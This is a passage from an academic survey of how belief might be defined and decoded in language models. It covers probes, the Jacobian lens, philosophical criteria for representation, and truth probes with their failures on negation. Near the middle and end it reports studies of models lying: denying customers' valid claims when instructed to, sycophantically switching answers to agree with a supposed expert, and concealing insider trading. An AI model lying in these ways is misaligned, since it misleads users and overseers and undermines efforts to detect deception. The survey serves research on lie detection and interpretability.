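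The argument begins at the last layer, where a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. If two models give identical scores for every input, the activations span the whole space, and neither matrix discards any direction, then an invertible matrix turns one model's final activations into the other's. If the output layer also adds constants, the two sets of activations can differ by a shift as well. The permitted changes are therefore the affine ones, h ↦ Ah + b with A invertible.

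Their theorem then says which families survive. Let V be a set of continuous scoring functions on activations such that

1. any weighted sum of functions in V is also in V, and finitely many functions suffice to build all of V in this way; and
2. if f is in V and g is an invertible affine map, the function h ↦ f(g(h)) is in V.

Then V is either the zero function alone or the set of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds the squares of the activation's entries and their pairwise products. Probes restricted to a few entries or products fail the second condition, because changing coordinates can turn one entry into a mixture of them all. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, a full quadratic probe carried over to new coordinates gave the same scores to about eleven decimal places, while a probe restricted to 50 chosen products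 did far worse than predicting the average.

The theorem does not fix ℓ, and in the worked example the result depends on it. Y is the product ab, a polynomial of degree 2, so linear decoders recover 0 bits about Y from the input and quadratic decoders recover 1 bit. Lee and Kondor tested nearly the same case by embedding two signs in a 64-dimensional space and using probes to predict whether the signs were equal. A linear probe reached 50.1% accuracy and a quadratic probe reached 100%. With ℓ = 2, a decoder-based definition would imply that both Stepwise and Direct already hold Y at the input, before either has computed anything. With ℓ = 3, it would imply the same about the output sab.

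The theorem relies heavily on its first condition, which is a stipulation about simplicity. The family of perceptrons with 256 hidden units is unchanged by affine changes, since the first layer can absorb them, but the theorem excludes it because the sum of two such perceptrons may need 512 units. Lee and Kondor did not keep to complete families in practice. To detect whether a subject and verb agree in number, they combined the outputs of simpler probes on Pythia-410M, a small language model. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) was 0.755 for a linear combination, 0.872 for a full quadratic one and 0.955 for a quadratic one restricted to a single product of weighted sums. The full quadratic had apparently overfitted.

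Invariance also conflicts with a requirement from the previous section. Linear decoders needed a cap on their weights to stop tiny changes to a network from causing large jumps in V-information. But one can divide every activation at a relu layer by 100 and multiply the next layer's incoming weights by 100 without changing the network's output. A decoder would then need weights 100 times as large to make the same predictions, and those weights might exceed the cap. One could set the cap relative to the spread of the activations, but that spread depends on which inputs the experimenter uses. Lee and Kondor themselves note that the symmetries of middle layers may not be affine. Experimenters usually look for beliefs in those layers.

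### The case for linear decoders

Many researchers choose linear probes because they think networks represent things linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of this idea to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who held that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If every belief were a direction, linear decoders would be the right family because of how the network itself represents beliefs.

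The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several other models represent numbers along a spiral. Some recurrent networks, an older design, store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is well supported, but it can't justify a definition, because evidence that one feature is linear gives little reason to think another is. The main theoretical arguments for linearity that the survey reviews apply only to the last layer.

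A linear probe can read some information from a non-linear arrangement. If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a straight line can separate Monday from the other six days, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A linear definition of belief could therefore credit the model with believing that today is Monday but not that today is one of those three days, even if its later layers could read both equally well.

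The choice of which property to decode matters as much as the choice of decoder family. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while linear probes for the current player's and the opponent's pieces were right 99% of the time. The two descriptions carry the same information if you know whose turn it is, but anyone who had tried only black and white would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

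Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to derive linearity from the transformer's design. Attention heads and the output layer read activations linearly, by multiplying them by fixed matrices, so the information they extract must lie along the same directions in every context. Saurez, Lee and Har call this result a necessity theorem, but it covers only "communicable" features, and their definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear reader can recover it. The theorem therefore explains what follows if a feature is linearly decodable, but doesn't show that beliefs must be linearly decodable.

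When the reader isn't linear, a linear probe can miss information that the network uses, as one of their own experiments shows. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a perceptron. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a regular circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded. An ordinary transformer has a linear output layer, but each of its layers also contains a small non-linear network, which can use information that no linear probe can find.

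A linear probe can also succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from an established result about random features. If a network with random weights is wide enough, a weighted sum of its outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In the paper's simulation, once an untrained network had about 100 units, a probe on it recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly and performed as well as a probe on a trained network.

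They therefore recommend also measuring how much of the variation in the activations the quantities predict. At 1,024 units, the quantities predicted about 20% of the variation in the untrained network, 78% in a trained one and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights, although a probe could recover the quantities almost perfectly from all three.

Their main test used DINOv3, an image model, and cartoon scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Linear probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88 from the trained model and 0.33 from an untrained copy. When the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it, the untrained copy's R² rose to 0.66. A random-network baseline is worth having because it shows how well a probe can score without any training of the network, but the baseline can double depending on how the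 probe's penalty is set. In the reverse direction, positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. The researchers conclude that pretrained models lie between a random feature map and a truly linear representation of these quantities. They tested only vision models, so the corresponding figures for truth or belief in language models are unknown.

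### Decoders built from the network's own weights

All the rules so far need labels, and the labels record facts rather than beliefs. An alternative is to use the network's own output layer as the decoder. In a language model, this layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix W_U and converts the result into probabilities over words. The logit lens applies the output layer to an earlier activation, skipping the layers in between. This tends to work well in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the network may store the same content along different directions.

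Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. They ask how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final activation at the same or a later position t′. The answer for one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and they average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

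J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation promotes them, on average across contexts, in the model's current or later output. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. A related method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

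In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the output. These readouts use no labels and no fitted probe. The experimenter still chooses which prompts to average over, but the researchers report that changing the number of prompts did not change the qualitative results.

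The lens results also affect how to interpret Kutluozen and colleagues' reverse measure, because they show that a state can account for very little of an activation's variation and still strongly influence what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from a few of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

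The averaging in J_ℓ can cancel out opposite effects, as Stepwise shows. Stepwise outputs |c + s| − 1. When c and s are both +1, a small increase in c raises the output, and when both are −1, it lowers the output by the same amount. In the other cases, c + s is 0, at the bottom of the V-shaped curve, and the derivative computed from the relus is 0. The average is zero, so the Jacobian lens would not detect c at the layer where c equals Y. If s were +1 in 90% of cases, so that Stepwise usually reported Y correctly, the average would be 0.4. The lens would then detect c, but would give s the same weight. The lens may therefore work well for finding what a mostly truthful model holds, but poorly for finding states whose effect on speech reverses from one context to another, which a model that sometimes lies could have.

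A list of words also doesn't show what a model believes. "Seven" could appear in the readout because the model takes 3² − 2 to be seven, is considering that answer, or intends to deny it. One could instead compare the scores for "yes" and "no", as *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does. The study tested Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B on 16 cases about whether a customer was entitled to something, with instructions either to be honest or to deny the claim. The "yes" score minus the "no" score was similar under both instructions while the models read the question, but at the point of answering it was lower under the instruction to deny. The study warns against treating this difference as a direct measure of belief, and rightly, because a lens that detects what a model is inclined to say will also detect a lie it is about to tell.

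### Facts about the network and preferences of the analyst

Suppose two analysts know every weight in a network and make no mistakes. If they could follow the same rule and still choose different decoders, the rule depends on their preferences where their choices differ.

| Rule | What the analysts could still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | The control task, and how much accuracy to give up for selectivity |
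| Description length | The candidate families, and the number of labels |
| Accuracy–complexity frontier | The measure of complexity, and the point on the curve |
| Most powerful decoder | Nothing |
| Architectural bottleneck | The component, and how its output expresses a verdict |
| Affine invariance | The degree of the polynomials |
| Linearity | The cap on the weights |
| Jacobian lens | The prompts to average over, and the words that express a verdict |

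Selectivity, description length and the frontier produce real measurements, but they rely on the analyst's preference for simple decoders. Affine invariance relies on preference only in part, because it uses a fact about the output layer to exclude some families but lets the analyst choose the degree. Using the most powerful decoder removes the analyst's preference entirely, but the result is a fact about the text.

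Requiring linear decoders is different because it rests on a claim that could be false. The requirement reflects how the network works if the part of the network that reads the activation is also linear. If that part is non-linear, choosing a linear decoder is a guess about the particular feature, and the guess is wrong for some features.

The architectural bottleneck and the Jacobian lens come closest to measuring facts about the network. The bottleneck measures what the network's parts could decode, and the lens measures which outputs its activations make more likely. Their results can differ, as they do at Stepwise's first hidden layer, where a probe with the next stage's architecture can decode Y perfectly but the Jacobian lens detects nothing.

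## What decoded information must satisfy to count as a belief

Even if a simple decoder can recover information from a network, the decoded state must meet further conditions to count as a belief. Anyone can read a tree's age by counting its rings, but the tree has no belief about its age. Philosophers have made several proposals about what these conditions are.

### Why decodability is not enough

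The argument runs as follows.

1. A belief can be false, guides what its holder does, and fits with the holder's other beliefs.
2. A state can be decodable and have none of these features.
3. So a decodable state need not be a belief.

Some decodable states may be beliefs, but anyone who infers belief from decodability alone relies on unstated premises about the state.

Suppose that a language model's task is to name the country a sentence is about, and that a linear probe at a middle layer detects with 99% accuracy whether the sentence is about Paris, France. We'll call the part of the activation that the probe reads the "Paris state."

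Beliefs are the kind of state that can be false. The particular belief that 2 + 2 = 4 can't be, but people who are bad at arithmetic have plenty of false beliefs of the same kind. Decodability doesn't guarantee that a state can be false. A tree may grow two rings in a year interrupted by drought, and someone who then counts one year too many has made the mistake, not the tree. Likewise, if a probe reports "about Paris" for "We drove from Dallas to Paris in two hours", which is about Paris, Texas, the mistake may be in the probe rather than the network.

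*The belief-action gap in language model agents* presents what its probes decode as an agent's beliefs. The position probe's top prediction was correct in 34.8% of cases before the agent reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. If decoding defined belief, this drop would mean that reasoning made the agent much worse at knowing where it was. It is at least as likely that the probe became worse at decoding the position.

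*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's well-known formulation of the premise that belief guides action. On his account, someone believes P if she has a disposition to do things that would usually get her what she wants, provided that P and the rest of her beliefs were true. This requires only a disposition, so a belief about Saturn's moons can count even if it never affects what somebody does, because it would if she entered a quiz. The definition does presuppose desires, which a language model may lack. Herrmann and Levinstein propose a weaker requirement, that true beliefs help to explain skilful performance. The Paris state might not meet even this requirement, since later layers may not use it.

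The premise that beliefs fit together is the weakest of the three, because people contradict themselves. Donald Davidson held that "beliefs" that mostly failed to cohere would not be beliefs, and this milder claim is enough for the argument. A model that treats a sentence as being about Paris should usually treat it as being about France too, and a probe for Paris alone can't show whether it does.

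Researchers also use the word "belief" for things that need none of these features. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process after seeing its outputs so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from a model's activations, and did far worse when the researchers shuffled the probabilities or replaced them with random ones. This is good evidence that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense, because "belief state" here is the name of the quantity the probes predict.

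### Four sets of conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for when activations represent a property of the input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a rival set of criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply specifically to belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect conditions from several philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all.

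| Requirement on the state | Harding | Yetman | Herrmann and Levinstein | Goldstein and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Information | Information | Accuracy | Informational theories |
| Affects behaviour | Use | Exploitability, behaviour, role | Use | Causal theories |
| Can be wrong | Misrepresentation | Rejected as a criterion | Redundant | No separate condition |
| Fits with other states | None | None | Coherence | Folk patterns of reasoning |
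| Works across subject matters | None | None | Uniformity | None |
| Mirrors the structure of what it represents | None | None | None | Structural theories |
| Arose through selection | None | None | None | Teleological theories |

A formal specification needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and none of these lists is presented as supplying them. Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, though she thinks experimenters could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice. Yetman claims that his conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. His conditions could therefore establish that a network represents something, but not that it doesn't.

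### Harding's criteria

Harding defines representation relative to a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The network's activations h represent a property Z if

- they carry information about Z (information);
- the network uses this information to perform the task (use); and
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input (misrepresentation).

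A probe that predicts Z well on new inputs establishes information. The other two criteria require an experimenter to change an activation from h to a(h) and see what happens to the output. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the network's later layers read Z. Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for them. Let G be the set of successful probes that might plausibly read Z in the way the later layers do. An intervention removes information about Z if every probe g in G becomes less certain:

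H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities the probe outputs. An intervention corrects the activation if every g in G moves closer to the true answer p:

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Both interventions must leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The network uses the information on a given input if removing it makes the output worse in an expected way. The activation misrepresents Z if correcting it makes the output better in an expected way.

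If the model uses the Paris state when processing "The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays", removing that information should make it less sure that the country is France. If the model instead starts answering in capital letters, the experimenter should suspect that the intervention disturbed something else. If the model answers "France" for the sentence about driving from Dallas, and switching off the Paris state changes the answer to "United States", then the state was misrepresenting the sentence.

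This account still requires choosing a decoder family, since its results depend on which probes are in G. Harding suggests linear probes, and the smallest ones that succeed, but treats both suggestions as defeasible and calls membership of G an open problem. Her account does give a standard for the choice, because the right probes are those that read the activation as the later layers do. Which probes do so is a fact about the network, even if nobody has discovered it.

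### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. She distinguishes it from having no representation at all. If the activations carry no information about whether sentences concern Paris, France, the model's answer about the drive from Dallas is a guess. The model misrepresents when its activations generally carry that information, but its later layers extract the wrong answer from this particular activation.

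In the first version of her paper, she held that if one explains behaviour by representations, it is "precisely misrepresentation" that explains a failure. In the revised version, she calls misrepresentation one source of failure. The network Stepwise shows why the change was needed. Suppose its task is to report Y. When s = −1, it gets every case wrong even though its internal value c always equals Y, so it fails without misrepresenting anything.

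For a similar reason, Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a criterion for telling representations from other states. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while one who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map on which only the highways are correct. Whether a representation leads to success depends on what the system does with it, so representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false.

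The map examples undermine Harding's original motivation more than the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. But they do expose a problem with her test. Suppose the Paris state also switches on for sentences about Lyon. The model still correctly answers "France", and switching the state off wouldn't improve the answer. Harding's test therefore doesn't count the state as misrepresenting anything, although it is plainly wrong. People often have harmless false beliefs, so a definition of belief can't count a state as false only when correcting it would improve performance.

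The point about knowledge is also of limited relevance here, because knowing p involves believing p, and a belief of that kind could have been false. One could accept Yetman's view of representation in general and still require that beliefs be capable of being false.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that beliefs can be false but consider a separate criterion for this redundant. If a model has a representation of truth, they argue, it can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. Testing for use already involves switching these values to see what happens. Their argument holds if we already know that the state represents truth. But suppose a decoded state matches the facts 95% of the time. It might represent truth and be wrong in the other 5% of cases, or it might accurately represent something else, such as what most people believe. Whether the state is wrong in those cases depends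 on what it represents, which decoding alone does not determine.

### From representation to belief

Even if the Paris state met all of Harding's criteria, it wouldn't show whether the model accepts what a sentence asserts, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" are both about Paris. At most, the model would have a belief about the sentence's topic. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a representation of truth, in which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses that mark to work out what to write. Yetman therefore reads their criteria as conditions on one type of representation.

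**Accuracy** requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly true on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the state gives credences, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, where a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting her real credences. A natural objection is that believers should be reasonable rather than right. It would be reasonable for a model trained only on books that placed Paris in Italy to believe them.

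Herrmann and Levinstein grant that this view is tenable and may even be more appealing philosophically. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also argue that true beliefs explain success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected or synthetic text. Accuracy is a sensible standard for finding beliefs in ordinary models, but it requires the analyst to decide in advance what the model ought to get right.

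Accuracy alone is not enough for decoded information to count as a belief, because other properties may coincide with truth in the test data. If every true sentence in a data set were about Paris and every false one about somewhere else, a state that tracked only whether a sentence was about Paris would match the truth labels perfectly.

Decoded verdicts should be **coherent**. They should be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they are credences, and they should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. The same decoder should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A state that only indicates that a sentence is about Paris would fail this test, because it would be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". An experimenter can check coherence without knowing the facts. But a decoder that tracks what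 most Westerners believe would also be coherent enough to pass.

**Uniformity** requires one decoding scheme to work across subject matters. If the same direction meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about plants, that would count as two schemes. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because it is meant to make the representation useful to people studying the model, who could train a decoder on settled facts and apply it to questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for different subjects and would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

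**Use** requires the model to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when determining its output. This is easy to check for grammar, since changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". For belief, the expected effect depends on the model's aims. Knowing where Paris is will help a model either inform or deceive, but its answers will differ. Yetman thinks the condition should be more precise, and would require the state to play a causal part in the mechanism behind robust behaviour.

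But even this would not separate belief from supposition. Suppose we prompt a model to assume, for a story, that Paris is in Italy. The model could mark many sentences as true or false on that assumption, keep the marks consistent across paraphrases, and use them in everything it writes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An accuracy requirement might count against such a state, but a supposition can also be true. The phrase "appropriate for belief" rules suppositions out, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not define the belief role precisely enough to turn the phrase into a test.

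### What theories of representation would add

The theories that Goldstein and Levinstein survey are attempts to say what gives a state its content.

Informational theories add little to decodability, since a successful probe already shows that a state carries information. They can also make error harder to explain. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and certain background conditions. Such information can't be false, so to allow for error Dretske had to tie a state's content to the information it carried during an earlier learning period.

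Causal theories, which Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Jerry Fodor, require the state to affect what the system does. This excludes information that the probe itself supplies. In a case they describe, a network trained on Othello moves might retain only the list of moves, while a probe that had learned the rules computed the board from that list. Similarly, a probe could learn that the Louvre is in Paris and output "about Paris" from an activation that encoded only the word "Louvre".

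Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The Paris state would have to lead the model towards other conclusions, for example that prices there are in euros. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement is similar, but it concerns only whether the verdicts agree, not how one state produces another.

Structural theories require relations among states to mirror relations among the things they represent. For example, the states for Paris, Lyon and Tokyo might be arranged like the cities on a map. Goldstein and Levinstein note that this mirroring alone can't determine what the states represent, because different sets of things can have the same relations. A map of three cities would also fit any three villages with the same layout.

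Teleological theories, such as Dretske's account of the magnetic bacteria, define a state's content by its function, which they usually trace to natural selection. If training gave the Paris state the function of indicating Paris, the state would be in error whenever it switched on for something else. This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the decoder. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to provide such functions, although training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. Harding points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, which complicates the argument. Theorists also disagree about unusual environments. If the Paris state developed on text that never mentioned Texas, some would deny that it misrepresents the drive from Dallas, because it is doing what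 it was selected to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that meeting all these conditions is not enough for belief, which also requires stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence on whether language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

### Conditions that hold in degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein say all four of their criteria can be met to different degrees. The more a state satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They argue that people aren't perfectly coherent either, so a strict requirement would deny beliefs to everyone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some support from behaviour alone, finding that attributing beliefs predicts what highly capable models do but was less useful for early ones.

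Because a state can meet each criterion to a different degree, a yes-or-no definition of belief needs a threshold for each one. A single overall threshold may not work, because there may be no overall ranking of states to apply it to. Suppose one state in a model is accurate on 95% of sentences but consistent across only 70% of paraphrases, while another is accurate on 85% and consistent across 95%. Herrmann and Levinstein give no weights for accuracy and coherence, and without them neither state is more belief-like than the other.

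Harding also writes of degrees, but mainly degrees of evidence. Real experiments can test only some of the probes in G and control for only some other properties, so they support a claim about representation more or less strongly. She says that how much support is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Evidence can be weak even for a fact that is not itself a matter of degree, so degrees of evidence are less of an obstacle to a specification.

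### Conditions that depend on the interpreter

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation both to play the right role in the model and to be useful to the people studying it. They accept that a state might play the role but be too hard for anyone to interpret or measure, and they say that such a state would not count. A model can therefore come to meet the criteria without any change to its weights, for example if researchers find no uniform representation of truth with today's probes but find one next year with a better technique.

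They reply that uniformity always requires a method that works across many subjects, and that only the available methods change. They also give a practical reason for accepting the dependence on available methods. They want a notion of belief that helps people predict, check and correct models, and a representation that nobody can find doesn't help them do that.

The usefulness of uniform representations is a reason to look for them first, but it doesn't justify making usefulness part of the definition of belief. If a model's representation of truth were too scattered for current methods to find, the model would count as having no belief-like representation, so it could lie without violating a rule against contradicting its beliefs. To avoid depending on current methods, we could specify a fixed family of decoders and require that some decoder in it work across subjects, whether or not anyone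 has found it. But whether a model met the definition would then depend on which family we chose.

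## Decoders trained on sentences labelled true and false

Researchers can look for a representation of truth by running a language model on sentences they already know to be true or false, then training a decoder on the model's activations to separate the true sentences from the false ones. They call this decoder a truth probe. If the probe is linear, its weights define a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space along which true and false sentences separate.

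### How to build a truth probe

Suppose the dataset consists of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy", half of them true. The experimenter records one activation vector for each sentence. Most studies use the vector at the final token, because it is the only one that can depend on the whole sentence, but some average the vectors of several tokens. Some researchers choose the layer where the activations for true and false sentences differ most relative to the variation within each group, while others fit a separate probe at every layer.

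To find the weights, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit the usual logistic probe, but subtract the average training activation from each activation and leave out the constant term.

The mass-mean probe is simpler. If μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true sentences and μ⁻ that of the false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(h) = θ·h

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used this as a classifier in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the classifier did worse than logistic regression on Llama-2-7B but about as well on the 13B and 70B versions.

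The mass-mean direction does not take into account how much activations vary within each group. Suppose true and false sentences differ by 2 on average in each of two independent entries of the activation, and the variance within each group is 1 in the first entry and 100 in the second. The mass-mean probe weights the entries equally, even though the second is much noisier. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe gives a random true sentence a higher score than a random false one only 61% of the time. Fisher's linear discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance within groups, shrinks the second weight by a factor of 100 and raises the figure to 92%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the two directions as opposite ends of a single family. A definition of belief that allowed only linear decoders would therefore also have to specify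 how to choose the weights.

The percentages in this example are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the measure that most recent studies report. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so even a perfect AUROC doesn't determine where to put the threshold between believing and not believing.

### Early results and the problem of negation

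Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They used Meta's OPT-6.7B and 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe, a perceptron with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth to see whether what it had learned applied to a new topic.

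Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B with an added set of sentences about capital cities. The probes' accuracy on the topic left out of their training ranged from 69% to 97%. These figures slightly overstate typical accuracy because each comes from the best of ten probes.

They then changed sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges below cover three late layers.

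| Test sentences | Negated sentences in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated companies | About scientific facts | 57–63% |

When the training data included negated sentences, it also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences, but the probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely accompanied truth in the training data. They also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains probes without truth labels, requiring instead that their verdicts on a sentence and its negation be consistent. These probes were 50–57% accurate and had usually learned to detect whether a sentence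 contained a negation.

Marks and Tegmark reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used short, unambiguous statements and found that the true ones were linearly separable from the false ones, and that truth directions transferred across topics and sentence structures.

### Separating truth from polarity

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the negation failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that the activations of true and false sentences separate in a space of two dimensions. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other tracks truth in a way that depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their account can be written as

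h = h₀ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where h₀ is the part of the activation unrelated to truth, t_G is the general direction and t_P the polarity-dependent one. The product τ·p is +1 when the sentence would be true without its "not". For "Paris is not in Italy", τ is +1 and p is −1, so the product is −1, because "Paris is in Italy" is false.

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds θ = 2(t_G + t_P). In a negated sentence, the truth-related part of the activation is τ(t_G − t_P), so it contributes

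2τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

to the score. If t_P is longer than t_G, this has the wrong sign, and the probe ranks true negated sentences below false ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels t_P and leaves θ = 2t_G, which works for both kinds if the two directions are perpendicular.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-2-27B and LLaMA2-13B. Two dimensions were still enough to separate true from false when sentences were joined by "and" or "or", or were written in German.

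Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences also works on negated ones depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4–10. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had analysed, each explained about 33%. The general direction then explained the larger share, and in the middle layers the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. The formula predicts this reversal if the general direction is shorter than the polarity-dependent one at first and longer later.

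A simple interpretation is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", and later layers incorporate the "not". Truth is the product of two signs, one for whether the affirmative version is true and one for polarity, just as Y is the product of a and b in the worked example. A linear decoder can't compute that product, so its success in the middle layers suggests that the network has already computed it. But a definition of belief based on a probe trained on affirmative sentences would give opposite answers at different depths. At layer 7, it would tend to imply that the model believes Paris is not in France.

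*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of source corpus both made truth probes perform worse in medical question answering, while a change in register had little effect.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Statements about cities and chemical elements are all plain factual claims. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on a wider range of statements, which were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. The fictional set included "Peter Pan can fly". They fitted logistic probes to layer 33, averaging over the tokens of each statement.

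They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then supplied true or false statements as its reply. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for dishonesty.

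| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four and to some earlier tests of deception, such as concealing insider trading. The two new sets of lies were the main exceptions. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

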